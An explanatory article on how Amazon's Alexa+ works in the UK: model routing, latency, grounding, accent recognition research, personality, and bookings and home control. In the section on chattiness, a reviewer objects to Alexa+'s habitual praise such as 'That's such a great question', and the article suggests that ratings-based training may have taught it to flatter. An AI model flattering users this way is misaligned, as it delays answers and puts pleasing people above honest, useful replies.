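Amazon has further reasons to change its mix of models. The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) reports that Amazon's payments to Anthropic will depend on the number of tokens it uses from 2027, and that Amazon has considered OpenAI's models as an alternative. The report names Alexa for Shopping, not Alexa+ as a whole, as dependent on Claude. The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race* reports that Amazon tested a planned Alexa+ agent on one of Anthropic's Sonnet models and projected more than $100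 million in chip costs for the agent in 2026.

Amazon is also changing its own range of models. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company was dropping several Nova models, including Premier and Omni, to concentrate on a single new one. At the start of December, Amazon unveiled Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo is twice as fast as comparable models. Amazon built Ergo for programming and multi-step tasks, and has not announced plans to use it in Alexa+. If Amazon did add Ergo to Alexa+, customers might not be told, because the router can switch models on Amazon's servers.

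### Why replies take time

Rupanagudi said that Alexa+ has a couple of seconds at most to acknowledge a request. Producing tokens takes up much of that time. A language model can process the tokens in a prompt together, but it has to write its output one token at a time because each depends on the ones before. Tran said that with the models Amazon used, an output token took several orders of magnitude longer than an input token.

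This is why Amazon turned off chain of thought, a technique in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The technique can improve accuracy and helps engineers find bugs. But under the invented figures for the large model above, 100 tokens of reasoning would add two seconds before Alexa+ did anything. Long-winded answers are a problem too. Fortune (2025) reported that some early testers thought the new Alexa tended to drone on.

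The biggest saving came from using the language model fewer times per request, which Amazon's engineers did by merging small API calls into larger ones. For example, a system might ask a model to find the room, then the lamps in it, and then the command to switch one on. If one API does all three, the model makes only one decision.

Much of every prompt is the same, including the instructions and the list of experts, so the system can use prompt caching to store the results of processing that part and reuse them. This works only if the unchanging text comes before the user's words. The engineers also replaced long identifiers, such as a device's serial number, with short placeholders and restored them afterwards. That shortened the prompt and made requests from different homes more alike, so more of them could use the cache.

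The order of the prompt also affects accuracy, because models tend to give more weight to instructions near the end. Putting an instruction at the beginning for speed may therefore make the answer less accurate.

### Why language models invent facts, and what grounding does

A language model writes by estimating which token is likely to come next. Given "The museum closes at", it might assign a probability of 60% to "five", 30% to "six" and the rest to other times. Systems often choose at random in proportion to these probabilities, which makes the writing less repetitive. About three in ten answers would then be "six". Always choosing the most likely token would make the answers more consistent but not necessarily right, because the museum may have changed its hours since the model was trained, or the training text may never have mentioned them. The model can still produce a fluent sentence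 with a plausible time in it.

Tran said that "turn on the lights" must work the same way every time, while "I'm bored" can lead to music one day and a conversation about holidays another. When the engineers tuned the system for speed and reliability, it became increasingly robotic, so they had to restore some of the variation in its replies.

Grounding reduces invented answers by giving the model the facts it needs. The system first retrieves relevant material, such as a weather forecast or a news article, and puts it in the prompt. The model then has to answer from that material instead of completing a sentence from its training. Grounding also works for devices in the home. Tran gave the example of a model that treats a house with five speakers as if it had 67, and then tries to play music on one that does not exist. Giving the model a list of the real speakers prevents this error.

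For British news, Amazon names five suppliers: the Guardian, the Press Association (PA), the Independent, Reach (which publishes the Daily Mirror and many local papers) and Future (whose titles include TechRadar and T3). In the US it announced partnerships with the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other outlets, and said they let Alexa+ give accurate, up-to-date news. The British suppliers presumably serve the same purpose, but Amazon has not explained how it selects their articles, whether the model receives the full text or how it checks the answers.

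Suppose a user asks who won yesterday's by-election. The result can't be in the training data of a model that finished training months ago. If the prompt includes a PA report of the result, the model only has to find the winner's name and put it in a sentence.

Alexa+ can still give a wrong answer. If the search returns an article written before the votes were counted, the model may present the favourite as the winner. It may also misread a correct article or combine two articles about different constituencies, and it will repeat any error the newspaper made. Agreement between several suppliers is weaker evidence than it seems, because other publishers reprint reports from PA, a news agency. For example, the same mistake in the Independent and a Reach paper may have come from PA.

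Grounding helps less when the answer is a judgement. Five accurate articles about a budget cannot establish whether it was a good one, and the choice of articles will influence the summary. Grounding also does not help when the system wrongly skips the search. Alexa+ has other safeguards that check the model's input and output for harmful content, but they might not flag a false statement about a by-election.

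### Turning the reply into speech

The speech synthesiser converts the finished reply, or the first part of it, into sound. Amazon has not published how long this step takes in Alexa+. The nearest figure is for the whole Nova Sonic model, which took just over a second on average to respond in tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis, according to GeekWire. Alexa+ may take longer, because it also has to choose experts and wait for other services.

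Tests of other voice systems show how much delay those extra steps can add. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) measured assistants that had to use outside tools while people spoke with natural hesitations. A chain of separate models for speech recognition, language and speech output took 10.12 seconds to complete a task and said its first word after 8.78 seconds. Google's Gemini Live 3.1, the fastest system, took 4.25 seconds in total. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime was the most accurate and took 6.89 seconds.

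The chain was slow because each model could start only after the previous one finished. Amazon overlaps Alexa+'s steps where it can, so Alexa+ should avoid some of that delay even if it also uses separate models.

Assistants can also fill the silence before an answer. A system called Ultravox said something like "Let me check on that" before nearly every lookup, and started speaking after 3.88 seconds. But it took 8.40 seconds to finish a task, partly because it didn't begin the lookup until it had spoken. It also interrupted the user 47.9% of the time.

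### Context across turns and devices

After the dinner plan, the user might say, "Make it eight, and one of them can't eat nuts." A language model can't interpret that sentence without the earlier exchange, and it normally keeps no record of a conversation between requests, so the system has to include that exchange in the prompt each time. This is the main reason Alexa+ can handle follow-up questions that the original Alexa could not, such as asking about the weather "there" after booking a cab.

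If the prompt grows too long, the reply slows down and important details become harder to pick out, so Amazon condenses earlier conversations into summaries. Tran said the team decided what to keep by trial and error. A summary might keep the menu but omit the word "vegetarian", and Alexa+ could later suggest a replacement dish containing chicken.

Amazon says customers can move a conversation from an Echo to another device and keep their previous chats and preferences. To do this, Amazon must store the conversation on its servers and link it to the customer's account, not just to the Echo.

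Some context, such as which room the user is in, should not carry over when a conversation moves from an Echo to a phone. On an Echo, "turn off the lights" usually means the lights in the same room. If the user says it into a phone away from home, Alexa+ has to use the earlier conversation, ask which lights they mean, or guess.

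## How Amazon adapted Alexa+ to British speech and manners

Someone in Newcastle might tell an Echo, "It's nippy in here, turn the heating up." To respond well, Alexa+ has to recognise the words in a Geordie accent, interpret "nippy" as cold, and reply without irritating the speaker. Speech recognition handles the accent, while the language model handles the vocabulary and the wording of the reply, so Alexa+ could be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

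The UK and Ireland have more than 40 accents between them. According to Amazon, engineers, designers and speech scientists at its Cambridge Tech Hub tuned the models for British users and invented new techniques for understanding speech. Ellis reported Amazon's claim that Alexa+ would have no trouble understanding even strong regional accents, because the company had trained it on large amounts of data from across the UK.

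Amazon has not published error rates by accent to support this. The University of Sheffield's *Ey up, AI! Landmark study helps AI better understand accents and dialects* cites a survey in which 52% of UK residents, and 71% of those in Scotland, worried that AI might struggle to understand them.

### How researchers count recognition errors

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with what the speaker said and count three kinds of error. A substitution replaces one word with another, a deletion leaves a word out, and an insertion adds a word that nobody said.

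word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

If a user says "turn the heating down in the back bedroom" and the software transcribes it as "turn the eating down in the bedroom", it has substituted "eating" for "heating" and deleted "back". That is two errors in eight words, an error rate of 25%.

The two errors count equally, but the one affecting "back" would cause more trouble. A language model could probably correct "eating" to "heating", because "eating" makes no sense as something to turn down and the house has a thermostat. It could not recover "back" from the transcript, so in a house with several bedrooms Alexa+ would have to ask which one or risk cooling the wrong room.

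Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) make the same point in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* with the sentence "I was at home". The transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" both have an error rate of 25%, but only the second reverses the meaning.

### How well other systems recognise British accents

Tests of other companies' software give some idea of how hard Amazon's task is. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's Whisper on phone calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland and a housing association in the south-east. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) tested Rev AI, a commercial transcription service, on recorded conversations. Serditova and Tang chose Rev AI because it had done best of the four systems compared in *Automatic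 Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English* (Serditova, Tang and Steffens, 2025), where Google's and Deepgram's systems had error rates of 40% to 60% on a sample of the same recordings.

Harrington and her co-authors tested a variant of Whisper on the speech of young men from Bradford and Leicester. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) at the bank NatWest recorded people reading out questions about their spending. They compared 11 speech recognition set-ups on the recordings, with and without simulated noise.

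| Study | Speakers | Speech | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torgbi and colleagues | Callers and advisers, north-east Scotland | Phone calls | Whisper large-v3 | 33.6% |
| Torgbi and colleagues | Callers and advisers, south-east Scotland | Phone calls | Whisper large-v3 | 22.2% |
| Serditova and colleagues | 160 people from the Newcastle area | Conversation | Rev AI | 32.0% |
| Harrington and colleagues | 13 men from Bradford and Leicester | Conversation in a quiet room | CrisperWhisper | About 10% |
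| Haq and colleagues | 90 people in four accent groups | Questions read aloud | 11 set-ups | 11.1% to 20.0% |

Harrington and her co-authors counted a misheard phrase as one error even when it covered several words, so the Bradford and Leicester figure would be somewhat higher by the standard count.

Accent alone does not explain the high rates. Whisper's error rate was only 3.6% on studio recordings of people with accents from across the British Isles reading sentences aloud. The Scottish callers were speaking spontaneously, over the phone and sometimes in dialect. Whisper's developers may also have trained it on the studio recordings. Requests to an Echo are short, like the read sentences, but they are spontaneous and may come from across the kitchen.

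Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of accent in *Connecting the Dots* (2026). They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on the same collection of studio recordings and found that error rates averaged about 9 percentage points higher for Irish English than for southern British English. The gap narrowed over the period but grew again with the most recent releases, and in the newest system, from Meta, it was back to the average. The systems came from different developers with different aims, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it does show that a newer model isn't always better for every accent.

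The NatWest results were more encouraging. In ten of the 11 set-ups, the error rates of the best and worst accent groups differed by at most 3.3 percentage points. Scottish speakers had a lower error rate than southern English speakers in eight of them. The group that most often did worst combined Northern Irish, Mancunian, Yorkshire, Welsh and Midlands speakers.

The eleventh set-up is more relevant to a voice assistant because it processed speech in one-second pieces, as a system might do to respond quickly. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR model, and its error rate was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and 12.9% for southern English ones. When the same model processed each recording whole, the Scottish rate fell to 11.4%. Alexa+ also starts working before the user has finished speaking, so Amazon would need to test it with different accents under those conditions.

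Noise affected error rates more than accent did in most of the set-ups. The average error rate was 6.0% on clean recordings, 11.8% with background noise or music and 20.0% with other people talking. A Glaswegian in a quiet room may therefore have less trouble with Alexa+ than a Londoner in a noisy kitchen.

### What the software gets wrong

In recordings of 83 people, Serditova and Tang traced about 3,000 transcription errors to features of Newcastle English, and 61% of those errors came from pronunciation. Vowels caused many of these. The software wrote "lake" for "like" and "may" for "my" because the speakers' vowel in "like" and "my" was close to a southerner's vowel in "lake" and "may". Newcastle speakers often tighten the throat when they pronounce p, t or k in the middle of a word, which weakens the consonant. The software wrote "bump" for "bottom" and "a market" for "supermarket" as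 a result.

*Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties* found that fast speech caused more errors for everyone. Slowing down, a natural response to being misunderstood, did not consistently improve results for people with lower-status accents.

Names are another weak point. In the recordings from Bradford and Leicester, the software got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. It turned a remark about doing Urdu lessons in Bradford into "You can do it in Brazil". A language model can't easily detect that mistake, because the sentence makes sense. About a quarter of the substitutions similarly made sense and resembled what the speaker had said, but changed the meaning.

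NatWest's researchers also measured how such errors affect an assistant. They passed each transcript to a language model that had to turn it into an instruction, much as Alexa+ does. One customer's question, "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?", reached the model as "Hi Monte Santesco last year", and the model did nothing, so the customer could at least try again. Transcribing "60" as "sixteen" or "six" was worse, because the model then added up the wrong number of days without indicating any doubt. A similar error on an Echo could set a 60-minute timer for 16 minutes.

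Of the 11 set-ups, those with lower word error rates almost always produced more correct instructions (correlation −0.93). But even on clean recordings, 21.9% of the instructions were wrong, so better speech recognition would not eliminate all the errors.

### The three techniques Amazon names

TechCrunch's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to the UK* quotes Amazon's account of how its Cambridge team prepared the assistant for British speakers. The team used regional embeddings, reinforcement learning and representations of speech that are neutral between accents. Amazon listed the same three techniques in its October 2026 announcement for Japan, so they are probably part of its general method for adapting Alexa+ to a new country.

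Amazon has not published how it uses any of them in Alexa+. Research papers explain how they work in other systems.

**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by scoring what it produces. Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, who work at Amazon in Seattle, applied it to a language model that transcribes speech. The model produces several transcripts of one recording, and each gets a reward equal to its word error rate with a minus sign in front. The training software then calculates how each transcript compares with the others:

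advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model produces three transcripts of the heating request. The first is perfect, the second has "eating" for "heating", and the third makes the same mistake and also leaves out "back". Their error rates are 0%, 12.5% and 25%, so the average reward is −12.5% and the advantages are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. Training makes the perfect transcript more likely and the worst one less likely.

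This reduced word error rates by up to 18.4% in relative terms, for example from 10.9% to 8.9% on German speech. The gains were much larger on recordings of meetings, which were unlike anything in the training data. On one set, the extra training cut the error rate of the larger of the two models from 228% to 39.7%. The original rate was so high because the model inserted almost two invented words for every real one.

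The paper does not report results for British accents. To improve recognition of those accents, Amazon would need recordings of British speakers with correct transcripts. It could also change the reward, since plain word error rate counts a mistake on "back" the same as a mistake on "the". *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) adds a reward for getting keywords right and a penalty for invented text. Amazon may also have used reinforcement learning on the assistant's replies, rewarding those that British people preferred to hear.

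With **accent-neutral speech representations**, the software converts speech into numbers that vary less between accents. A Yorkshire "bath" with a short vowel and a Surrey "bath" with a long one would normally produce different numbers, but accent-neutral training makes them more alike.

One way to do this is contrastive learning, which pulls matching examples together and pushes the rest apart. For accents, the matching examples can be recordings of the same sentence by different speakers. In *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR*, Thai, Dhruv and colleagues (2026) used this method to cut word error rates by up to 25% to 29% on accents missing from the training data. A 25% reduction would take an error rate of 20% down to 15%. They tested the method on L2-ARCTIC, a collection of recordings by people who speak English as a second language, rather than on British speakers.

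Another way is to train two models against each other. One tries to guess the accent from the representation, while the other learns to produce representations that hide it. There may be a shortcut that avoids retraining. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that information about accent was concentrated in a few middle layers of the model, and that they could adjust it there.

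Removing all trace of an accent would also remove useful information. A Newcastle "say" can sound like a southern "see", and in Serditova and Tang's recordings Rev AI wrote "see" for "say" 36 times and "say" for "see" 17 times. The software needs some indication of where the speaker comes from to choose the right word.

A speech model can account for a speaker's region by using a **regional embedding**, a list of numbers that the model learns to associate with that region. If the software adds the Newcastle embedding to its representation of the sound, the model can learn to treat the same vowel differently for speakers from Newcastle and Surrey.

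A model can combine accent-neutral representations with accent embeddings. *CrossAccent-TTS* (2026), a speech generation system, removes the accent from its representations of a speaker's voice and style, then adds an embedding for the target accent. Amazon may do something similar for speech recognition by removing differences that don't affect the words, then adding back a compact description of the speaker's region.

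The system would also have to determine which region applies to the user. An address is a poor guide because people move between regions, for example from Glasgow to Bristol. Software can estimate the accent from the voice, but *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings* (2026) warns that models often confuse accent with the individual speaker's voice. For example, if most of the Welsh recordings in the training data came from a few people with deep voices, the model might associate deep voices with Wales.

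Local recordings probably matter at least as much as whichever techniques Amazon uses. Torgbi and colleagues trained Whisper on 47 hours of calls from north-east Scotland, and its error rate on other calls from there fell from 33.6% to 24.0%. The rate for the south-east also fell, from 22.2% to 20.8%, so training on one Scottish accent seems to help a little with another. Amazon should be able to gather far more than 47 hours of British speech, so its claim about regional accents is plausible but unproven.

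### British words and conventions

Alexa+ has to work out which meaning a speaker intends when a word has several. Amazon's example is "cheers", which can mean thank you, goodbye or a toast. After a weather forecast, "cheers" means the user is satisfied and probably wants no reply. In "how do you say cheers in Polish?", it is a toast. "I'm knackered" means the speaker is tired, while "the boiler's knackered" means it has broken. A language model can usually infer the right meaning from the surrounding words, which the original Alexa, with its fixed intents, did badly.

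Amazon had already taught the original Alexa some regional vocabulary with help from the lexicographer Susie Dent. Customers could ask it for regional words for "hungry" or "gossip", and it could answer from a prepared list. Alexa+ should also be able to suggest a quick meal to someone who says "I'm clamming", Newcastle dialect for being hungry.

That works only if speech recognition gets the dialect word right. Rev AI often turned "nowt" (nothing) into "now" or "no", and "owt" (anything) into "out". It even repeatedly misheard "Geordie". If "there's nowt on my calendar" reaches the language model as "there's now on my calendar", the model's ability to interpret "nowt" doesn't help. Rev AI also sometimes replaced "me dad" with "my dad", but that would make no difference to someone who wants to phone him.

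According to Engadget, Alexa+ distinguishes between British and American date formats. 4/7 means 4 July in Britain but 7 April in the US, so an assistant that uses the wrong convention could put a dentist's appointment in the calendar three months early. This mistake is more likely when Alexa+ reads a date in an email or document, since spoken dates such as "the fourth of July" are rarely ambiguous. Thurrott's *Amazon’s Alexa+ Assistant is Now Rolling Out in the UK* adds that local teams worked on how British people say dates aloud.

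British brand names seem to have had some attention too. Expert Reviews reported that Alexa+ recognises pickled onion Monster Munch, a brand of crisps.

In the launch demonstrations, Alexa+ made some mistakes when speaking about football. It said "zero" in scores where British fans say "nil", and it mispronounced players' names.

The first problem probably arises because results services give scores as digits. The system has to turn the 0 in "2-0" into a word, and the right word depends on the subject: "nil" in football, "love" in tennis, often "oh" in a phone number. Names are difficult because speech software has to work out the pronunciation from the spelling, and Premier League players come from dozens of countries. Amazon can probably fix both problems with rules and pronunciation lists, but until it does, fans will quickly notice the mistakes.

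### How chatty a British assistant should be

The old and new assistants sound different even when they give the same information. In the BBC report *Amazon's Alexa has had an AI upgrade*, Kleinman describes asking the original Alexa before the launch whether she needed an umbrella. It said, "no rain is expected today". At the demonstration, Alexa+ told her she could "leave the brolly at home" because the forecast was sunny, and added that "you'll be sorted without it". The old answer was five words long and the new one 22, which is about two seconds compared with nine at an ordinary speaking pace.

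Amazon wants Alexa+ to have a personality. It says humour and regional expressions help technology feel as if it belongs in people's lives, and that the assistant's tone should change with the situation. Trevor Wood, a Cambridge-based lead scientist for Alexa, demonstrated this with the previous night's football. Alexa+ had a record that he supported Arsenal and announced "fantastic news mate" about their win. When he asked on behalf of a friend who supports Chelsea, it began "Tough night for Chelsea, mate" in a sad voice.

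Ellis found it slightly strange to hear "mate" in the assistant's female, middle-class voice. TechRadar's *Alexa+ promises an AI layer over everything* called the accent "posh" and joked that real British people rarely talk like that. Users can't choose a different accent, such as Liverpool's Scouse, though Alexa+ may understand it.

Part of the reason may be the recordings available for training. According to the BBC's *New AI voice tool trained to copy British regional accents*, much of the data behind artificial voices has come from North American or southern English speakers. The AI company Synthesia spent a year collecting regional British voices for its product. Amazon could afford to do the same, but a slightly wrong Scouse or Geordie accent might annoy people in Liverpool or Newcastle more than a southern one does.

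Slang carries a similar risk. Amazon said that Alexa+ might use "you're taking the mickey" or "Bob's your uncle" in conversation, and in Stuff's *Amazon launches Alexa+ in the UK*, Spencer Hart thought he heard "blimey" as well. He found this endearing but compared Alexa+ to an awkward man in a pub trying too hard to fit in.

Hart objected more strongly to the praise. Alexa+ often used phrases such as "That's such a great question" and "I'm so glad you asked", which he thought came from American customer service and sounded patronising in Britain. He would have preferred a more robotic answer that got to the point. These phrases are harder to defend than "brolly", because they delay the answer without adding information or local character. They may also be harder to remove than a single word. If Amazon trained the assistant on ratings from people who liked compliments, it would have learned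 to give them.

Amazon's case for personality is strongest in longer conversations. A user planning a holiday or talking about last night's match may enjoy some warmth, and a flat reply about a heavy defeat could seem tactless. The case is weaker for the short requests that have made up much of Alexa's use. Someone who asks about an umbrella on the way out mainly wants a yes or no. Amazon also says Alexa+ should fade into the background when people don't need it, which is hard to reconcile with a nine-second answer about the weather.

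Jessica Miller of the research firm CCS Insight told the BBC she expected the new style to divide users, with some enjoying the familiarity and others finding it disconcerting. A relative of TechRadar's Graham Barlow was in the second group: "I don’t even like talking to real people — and even less to AI."

These reactions come mostly from launch-day demonstrations that Amazon arranged. Reviewers' longer trials are a better test, because a joke that works once may grate with repetition. Eight months before the UK launch, Amazon was still working out how much personality the assistant should have. Panos Panay told Fortune (2025) that people want "a little personality" from an assistant, but that where the boundary lies was "an interesting question".

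## How Alexa+ books, buys and controls things

Alexa+ can book a table, order kitchen roll or turn down the heating. Many of these tasks happen in another company's systems. Alexa+ can either send requests to those systems through an API or open the company's website and work through the pages as a person would.

### API calls and websites

For a single action, such as setting a reminder, the language model picks an expert, one of that expert's APIs and the details to send. Longer tasks need several API calls in a row, each using the results of earlier ones. In Amazon's example, a customer wants to reserve a table for lunch and text a friend about it. Alexa+ has to make the reservation first, because the text needs to include the time and place.

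Some companies have no API that outsiders can use, or have one that covers only part of what customers want. Amazon therefore also built Alexa+ to complete tasks on companies' websites. Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025) announced a software development kit (SDK) for each method, the Action SDK for APIs and the Web Action SDK for websites. It also announced a Multi-Agent SDK, which, judging by its name, connects Alexa+ to other companies' AI agents.

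Websites are harder for software to use than APIs. A booking API might need only a restaurant, a time and the number of guests, and it returns either a confirmation or an error. On a website, the model may have to dismiss a cookie notice, find the calendar, choose a time and check the page after every click. If the company moves a button, the model may get stuck, but the API still works.

Only the API method is known to work in the UK. Amazon says Alexa+ reaches OpenTable, the restaurant booking service, through an API, and British customers could use the service from the first day. Amazon's UK launch announcement did not mention Alexa+ operating websites itself. That method may also have become less important elsewhere, since Amazon's developer page, *Build for Alexa+*, now offers companies three ways to connect, none of which involves Alexa+ operating a website.

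### Booking a table, step by step

At the London launch event, Daniel Rausch, the Amazon executive in charge of Alexa, used Alexa+ to book lunch. GB News' *Alexa+ launches in UK today* describes the demonstration, and Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*, a US help page, explains what happens between the steps that the audience saw. Together they give this sequence:

1. Rausch asked for Indian restaurants within walking distance. Alexa+ had to recognise a restaurant search and work out where he would be walking from.
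2. A list appeared on an Echo Show 11, and he picked a restaurant. Devices with screens show each restaurant's distance, type of food and rating.
3. He asked Alexa+ to find a gap in his calendar around lunchtime and book a table for two through OpenTable. If a customer leaves out details such as the time, Alexa+ may ask for them.
4. Alexa+ had to find a time that suited both the calendar and the restaurant. If the restaurant is full, it suggests others.
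5. Before booking, Alexa+ asks for permission to share some of the customer's profile details with the reservation service.
6. OpenTable takes the booking and emails a confirmation.
7. Alexa+ added the lunch to Rausch's calendar and drafted an email about it.

Customers can also ask Alexa+ to move or cancel a booking or change the number of guests. OpenTable's terms apply and may include a cancellation fee. If a restaurant doesn't take reservations through Alexa, the customer may get its contact details instead.

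Customers in Britain could already book restaurants by voice with the original Alexa. OpenTable's skill covered thousands of UK restaurants and opened with the command "Alexa, launch OpenTable". Alexa+ can also combine the booking with a calendar and an email in the same conversation. Amazon's pre-launch demonstrations included a similar restaurant booking, but Expert Reviews pointed out that Amazon had scripted them to show Alexa+ at its best.

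The extra steps also create more opportunities for failure. Suppose that a booking has four steps and that each one succeeds 95% of the time. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Alexa+. The chance that all four succeed is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If a booking took four steps and each succeeded 95% of the time, almost one booking in five would go wrong. For 95% of bookings to be right, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time. If a website needed 12 steps at 95% each, only 54% of bookings would be right.

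The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If Alexa+ or the customer noticed every mistake and retried the step once, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the four-step booking would succeed 99% of the time. Reading the details back before booking is worth the few seconds it takes. It can't catch every mistake, because a customer who hears the right restaurant and time won't know that Alexa+ later put the lunch on the wrong day in the calendar.

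### Which British services had arrived by December 2026

When Alexa+ launched in the UK, OpenTable was the only service Amazon listed as available for booking appointments or ordering from other companies. The other listed services provided music, radio, news or control of home devices. Amazon said it would add seven more "soon", mostly for bookings.

| Service | Use | Status on 5 December 2026 |
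|---|---|---|
| OpenTable | Restaurant tables | Available since launch |
| Philips, Hive | Lights, heating and other home devices | Available since launch |
| Amazon Music, Spotify, Apple Music | Music | Available since launch |
| More than 1,000 radio stations | Live radio | Available since launch |
| Just Eat | Takeaways and groceries | Promised, no launch notice found |
| Treatwell, Fresha | Hair and beauty appointments | Promised, no launch notice found |
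| Checkatrade, Bark | Tradespeople and other local services | Promised, no launch notice found |
| SevenRooms, Access Hospitality | Restaurant and pub bookings | Promised, no launch notice found |
| eDreams ODIGEO | Travel | Announced in October, UK launch unconfirmed |

The seven promised services had therefore probably not arrived by early December, though Amazon adds features gradually and may have introduced one without announcing it. Customers can check by opening the Alexa app and selecting "More" and then "Explore Alexa+ Services", according to another of Amazon's US help pages, *Connect Your Third-Party Services to Alexa+*.

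Just Eat made the most specific promise, saying in *DID SOMEBODY SAY…. “Alexa, what’s for dinner”?* that customers would be able to order from its 100,000 partner brands through Alexa+, and that it would work with Amazon in 2026 to make this possible. It has since launched its own voice assistant, in August, according to Retail Times' *Just Eat Takeaway.com launches AI Voice Assistant across Europe* (2026). In October it added AI-powered ordering through WhatsApp in England, which customers pay for in the Just Eat app, according to Corry (2026), in *Just Eat launches WhatsApp ordering*. People in Britain who want to order food by voice may therefore find it easier to use Just Eat's own service than to wait for Alexa+.

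Some descriptions of Alexa+ make the British service sound more complete than it is. MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Arrives in the UK, Free During Early Access* says that Alexa+ can order takeaway, book rides and schedule home repairs, but also reports that Just Eat was still "coming soon". The UK version of Amazon's help page *How to Book Rides with Alexa+* may be American text, since its sample request is for "a ride to the mall" and Amazon named no taxi company among its British partners.

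Alexa+ will also have to choose between competing services. Amazon's developer guide, *Alexa+ Add-ons*, says customers don't need to name a brand, because the software activates a service that matches the request. If Treatwell and Fresha both become available on Alexa+, someone who asks for a haircut on Saturday could get an appointment through either. That gives Amazon considerable influence over which company gets the business.

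### Travel bookings and the tools for new partners

In October 2026 the travel company eDreams ODIGEO announced that Alexa+ customers would be able to find and book flights, hotels and car hire through its platform. *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026) added package holidays and rail but, despite its headline, reported that the service would arrive "in the coming weeks". The companies did not say which countries would get it, so its arrival in the UK by 5 December is unconfirmed.

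The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside data and services. A company sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools for an AI model and runs them when the model calls them. eDreams ODIGEO's server searches for trips, and Alexa+ presents the options in conversation. The travel company is still responsible for customer support and for dealing with airlines and hotels.

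Amazon announced support for MCP on 23 July in *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026). A company that has built an MCP server for another AI assistant can reuse it for Alexa+, and Amazon's software inspects the server and proposes how to connect it. Amazon said Virgin Atlantic, Priceline, Lyft and FlixBus would be among the first companies to build services this way later in the year.

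In its July announcement, Amazon also introduced Amazon Wallet, which lets customers pay other companies with a card saved in their Amazon account, so they don't have to enter their details with each new service. Priceline, Taskrabbit and the cinema ticket sellers Fandango and Atom Tickets planned to use it in 2026.

Amazon did not say whether any of this would be available in the UK. The tools were in preview, and Amazon is still limiting access to selected partners. None of the companies it named for Wallet is on its list of British partners, so UK customers are unlikely to be able to pay for a takeaway or a cinema ticket this way yet.

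### Controlling lights, heating and cameras

Home control is a better test of what Alexa+ can do in Britain now, because Amazon already supports many of the devices. If a customer says "it's dark", Alexa+ will turn the lights on. *Ready to meet the new Alexa?*, Amazon's guide for UK customers, lists "it's too hot in here" as a way to adjust the temperature and "make it cosy" as a way to dim the lights.

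To respond to "it's dark", Alexa+ has to infer that the speaker wants more light, identify the room and find a lamp there. The inference can be wrong, as the speaker might be describing a television drama. Turning on the lights would then be irritating, but the mistake is obvious and easy to reverse. If Alexa+ turns off the heating after a passing remark, people may not notice until the house is cold.

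Customers can also create Routines by describing them aloud. A Routine is a set of actions that runs at a chosen time or after a chosen event. In Amazon's example, a customer asks for a Routine at 7:30 each morning with coffee, the news and advice on whether to take an umbrella. Amazon says setting this up could previously have taken 20 taps in the app. Other Routines can start at sunset, at the beginning of the month or when a particular person says "good morning".

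A mistake in a Routine can repeat every day until someone corrects it. If Alexa+ mishears "seven thirty" as "seven thirteen", for example, the coffee will be made too early each morning. A person who builds the Routine in the app sees the time on the screen, so it makes sense to ask Alexa+ to read back a Routine created by voice. Some of the Routines Amazon suggests are also better suited to other countries. One turns down the thermostat when the temperature outside exceeds 30 degrees, which would do little in a typical British home because the heating would already be off.

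Amazon reported in July that customers who upgrade to Alexa+ use it nearly 50% more for smart home control in the first month and set up twice as many Routines. Early enthusiasm may account for part of the increase.

The smart home toolkit that Amazon released in July could let Alexa+ control less common device functions. Manufacturers can upload a device's documentation or describe what it does, and the toolkit generates most of the connection. Amazon gives the example of a washing machine with 30 cycle options. A parent tells Alexa+ that a football shirt needs a deep clean but is labelled cold wash only, and Alexa+ selects a cold cycle with an extra rinse and a low spin. Bosch, Yale Home, Tapo and Eufy are among the first brands to use the toolkit. They sell products in Britain, but Amazon has not said which British models will work with it.

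Before the UK launch, Amazon also demonstrated Alexa+ searching video from its Ring security cameras. According to Expert Reviews, Alexa+ found and played a clip of a man climbing on bins. At the launch, Amazon said that customers would "soon" be able to ask whether a parcel had arrived, and its UK guide still describes the Ring summaries as coming soon. Some Ring features require a separate subscription. Searching footage is harder than switching on a lamp because the software has to recognise what the video shows, and if it misses a delivery, the parcel could be left on the doorstep all day.

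### Who confirms a purchase, and who puts it right

Alexa+ asks for confirmation before ordering household goods from Amazon. According to the help page, Alexa+ also confirms a ride request before completing the booking, and the ride company charges the default card on the customer's account with that company. Amazon does not explain in its launch announcement whose confirmation counts when several people are in the room.

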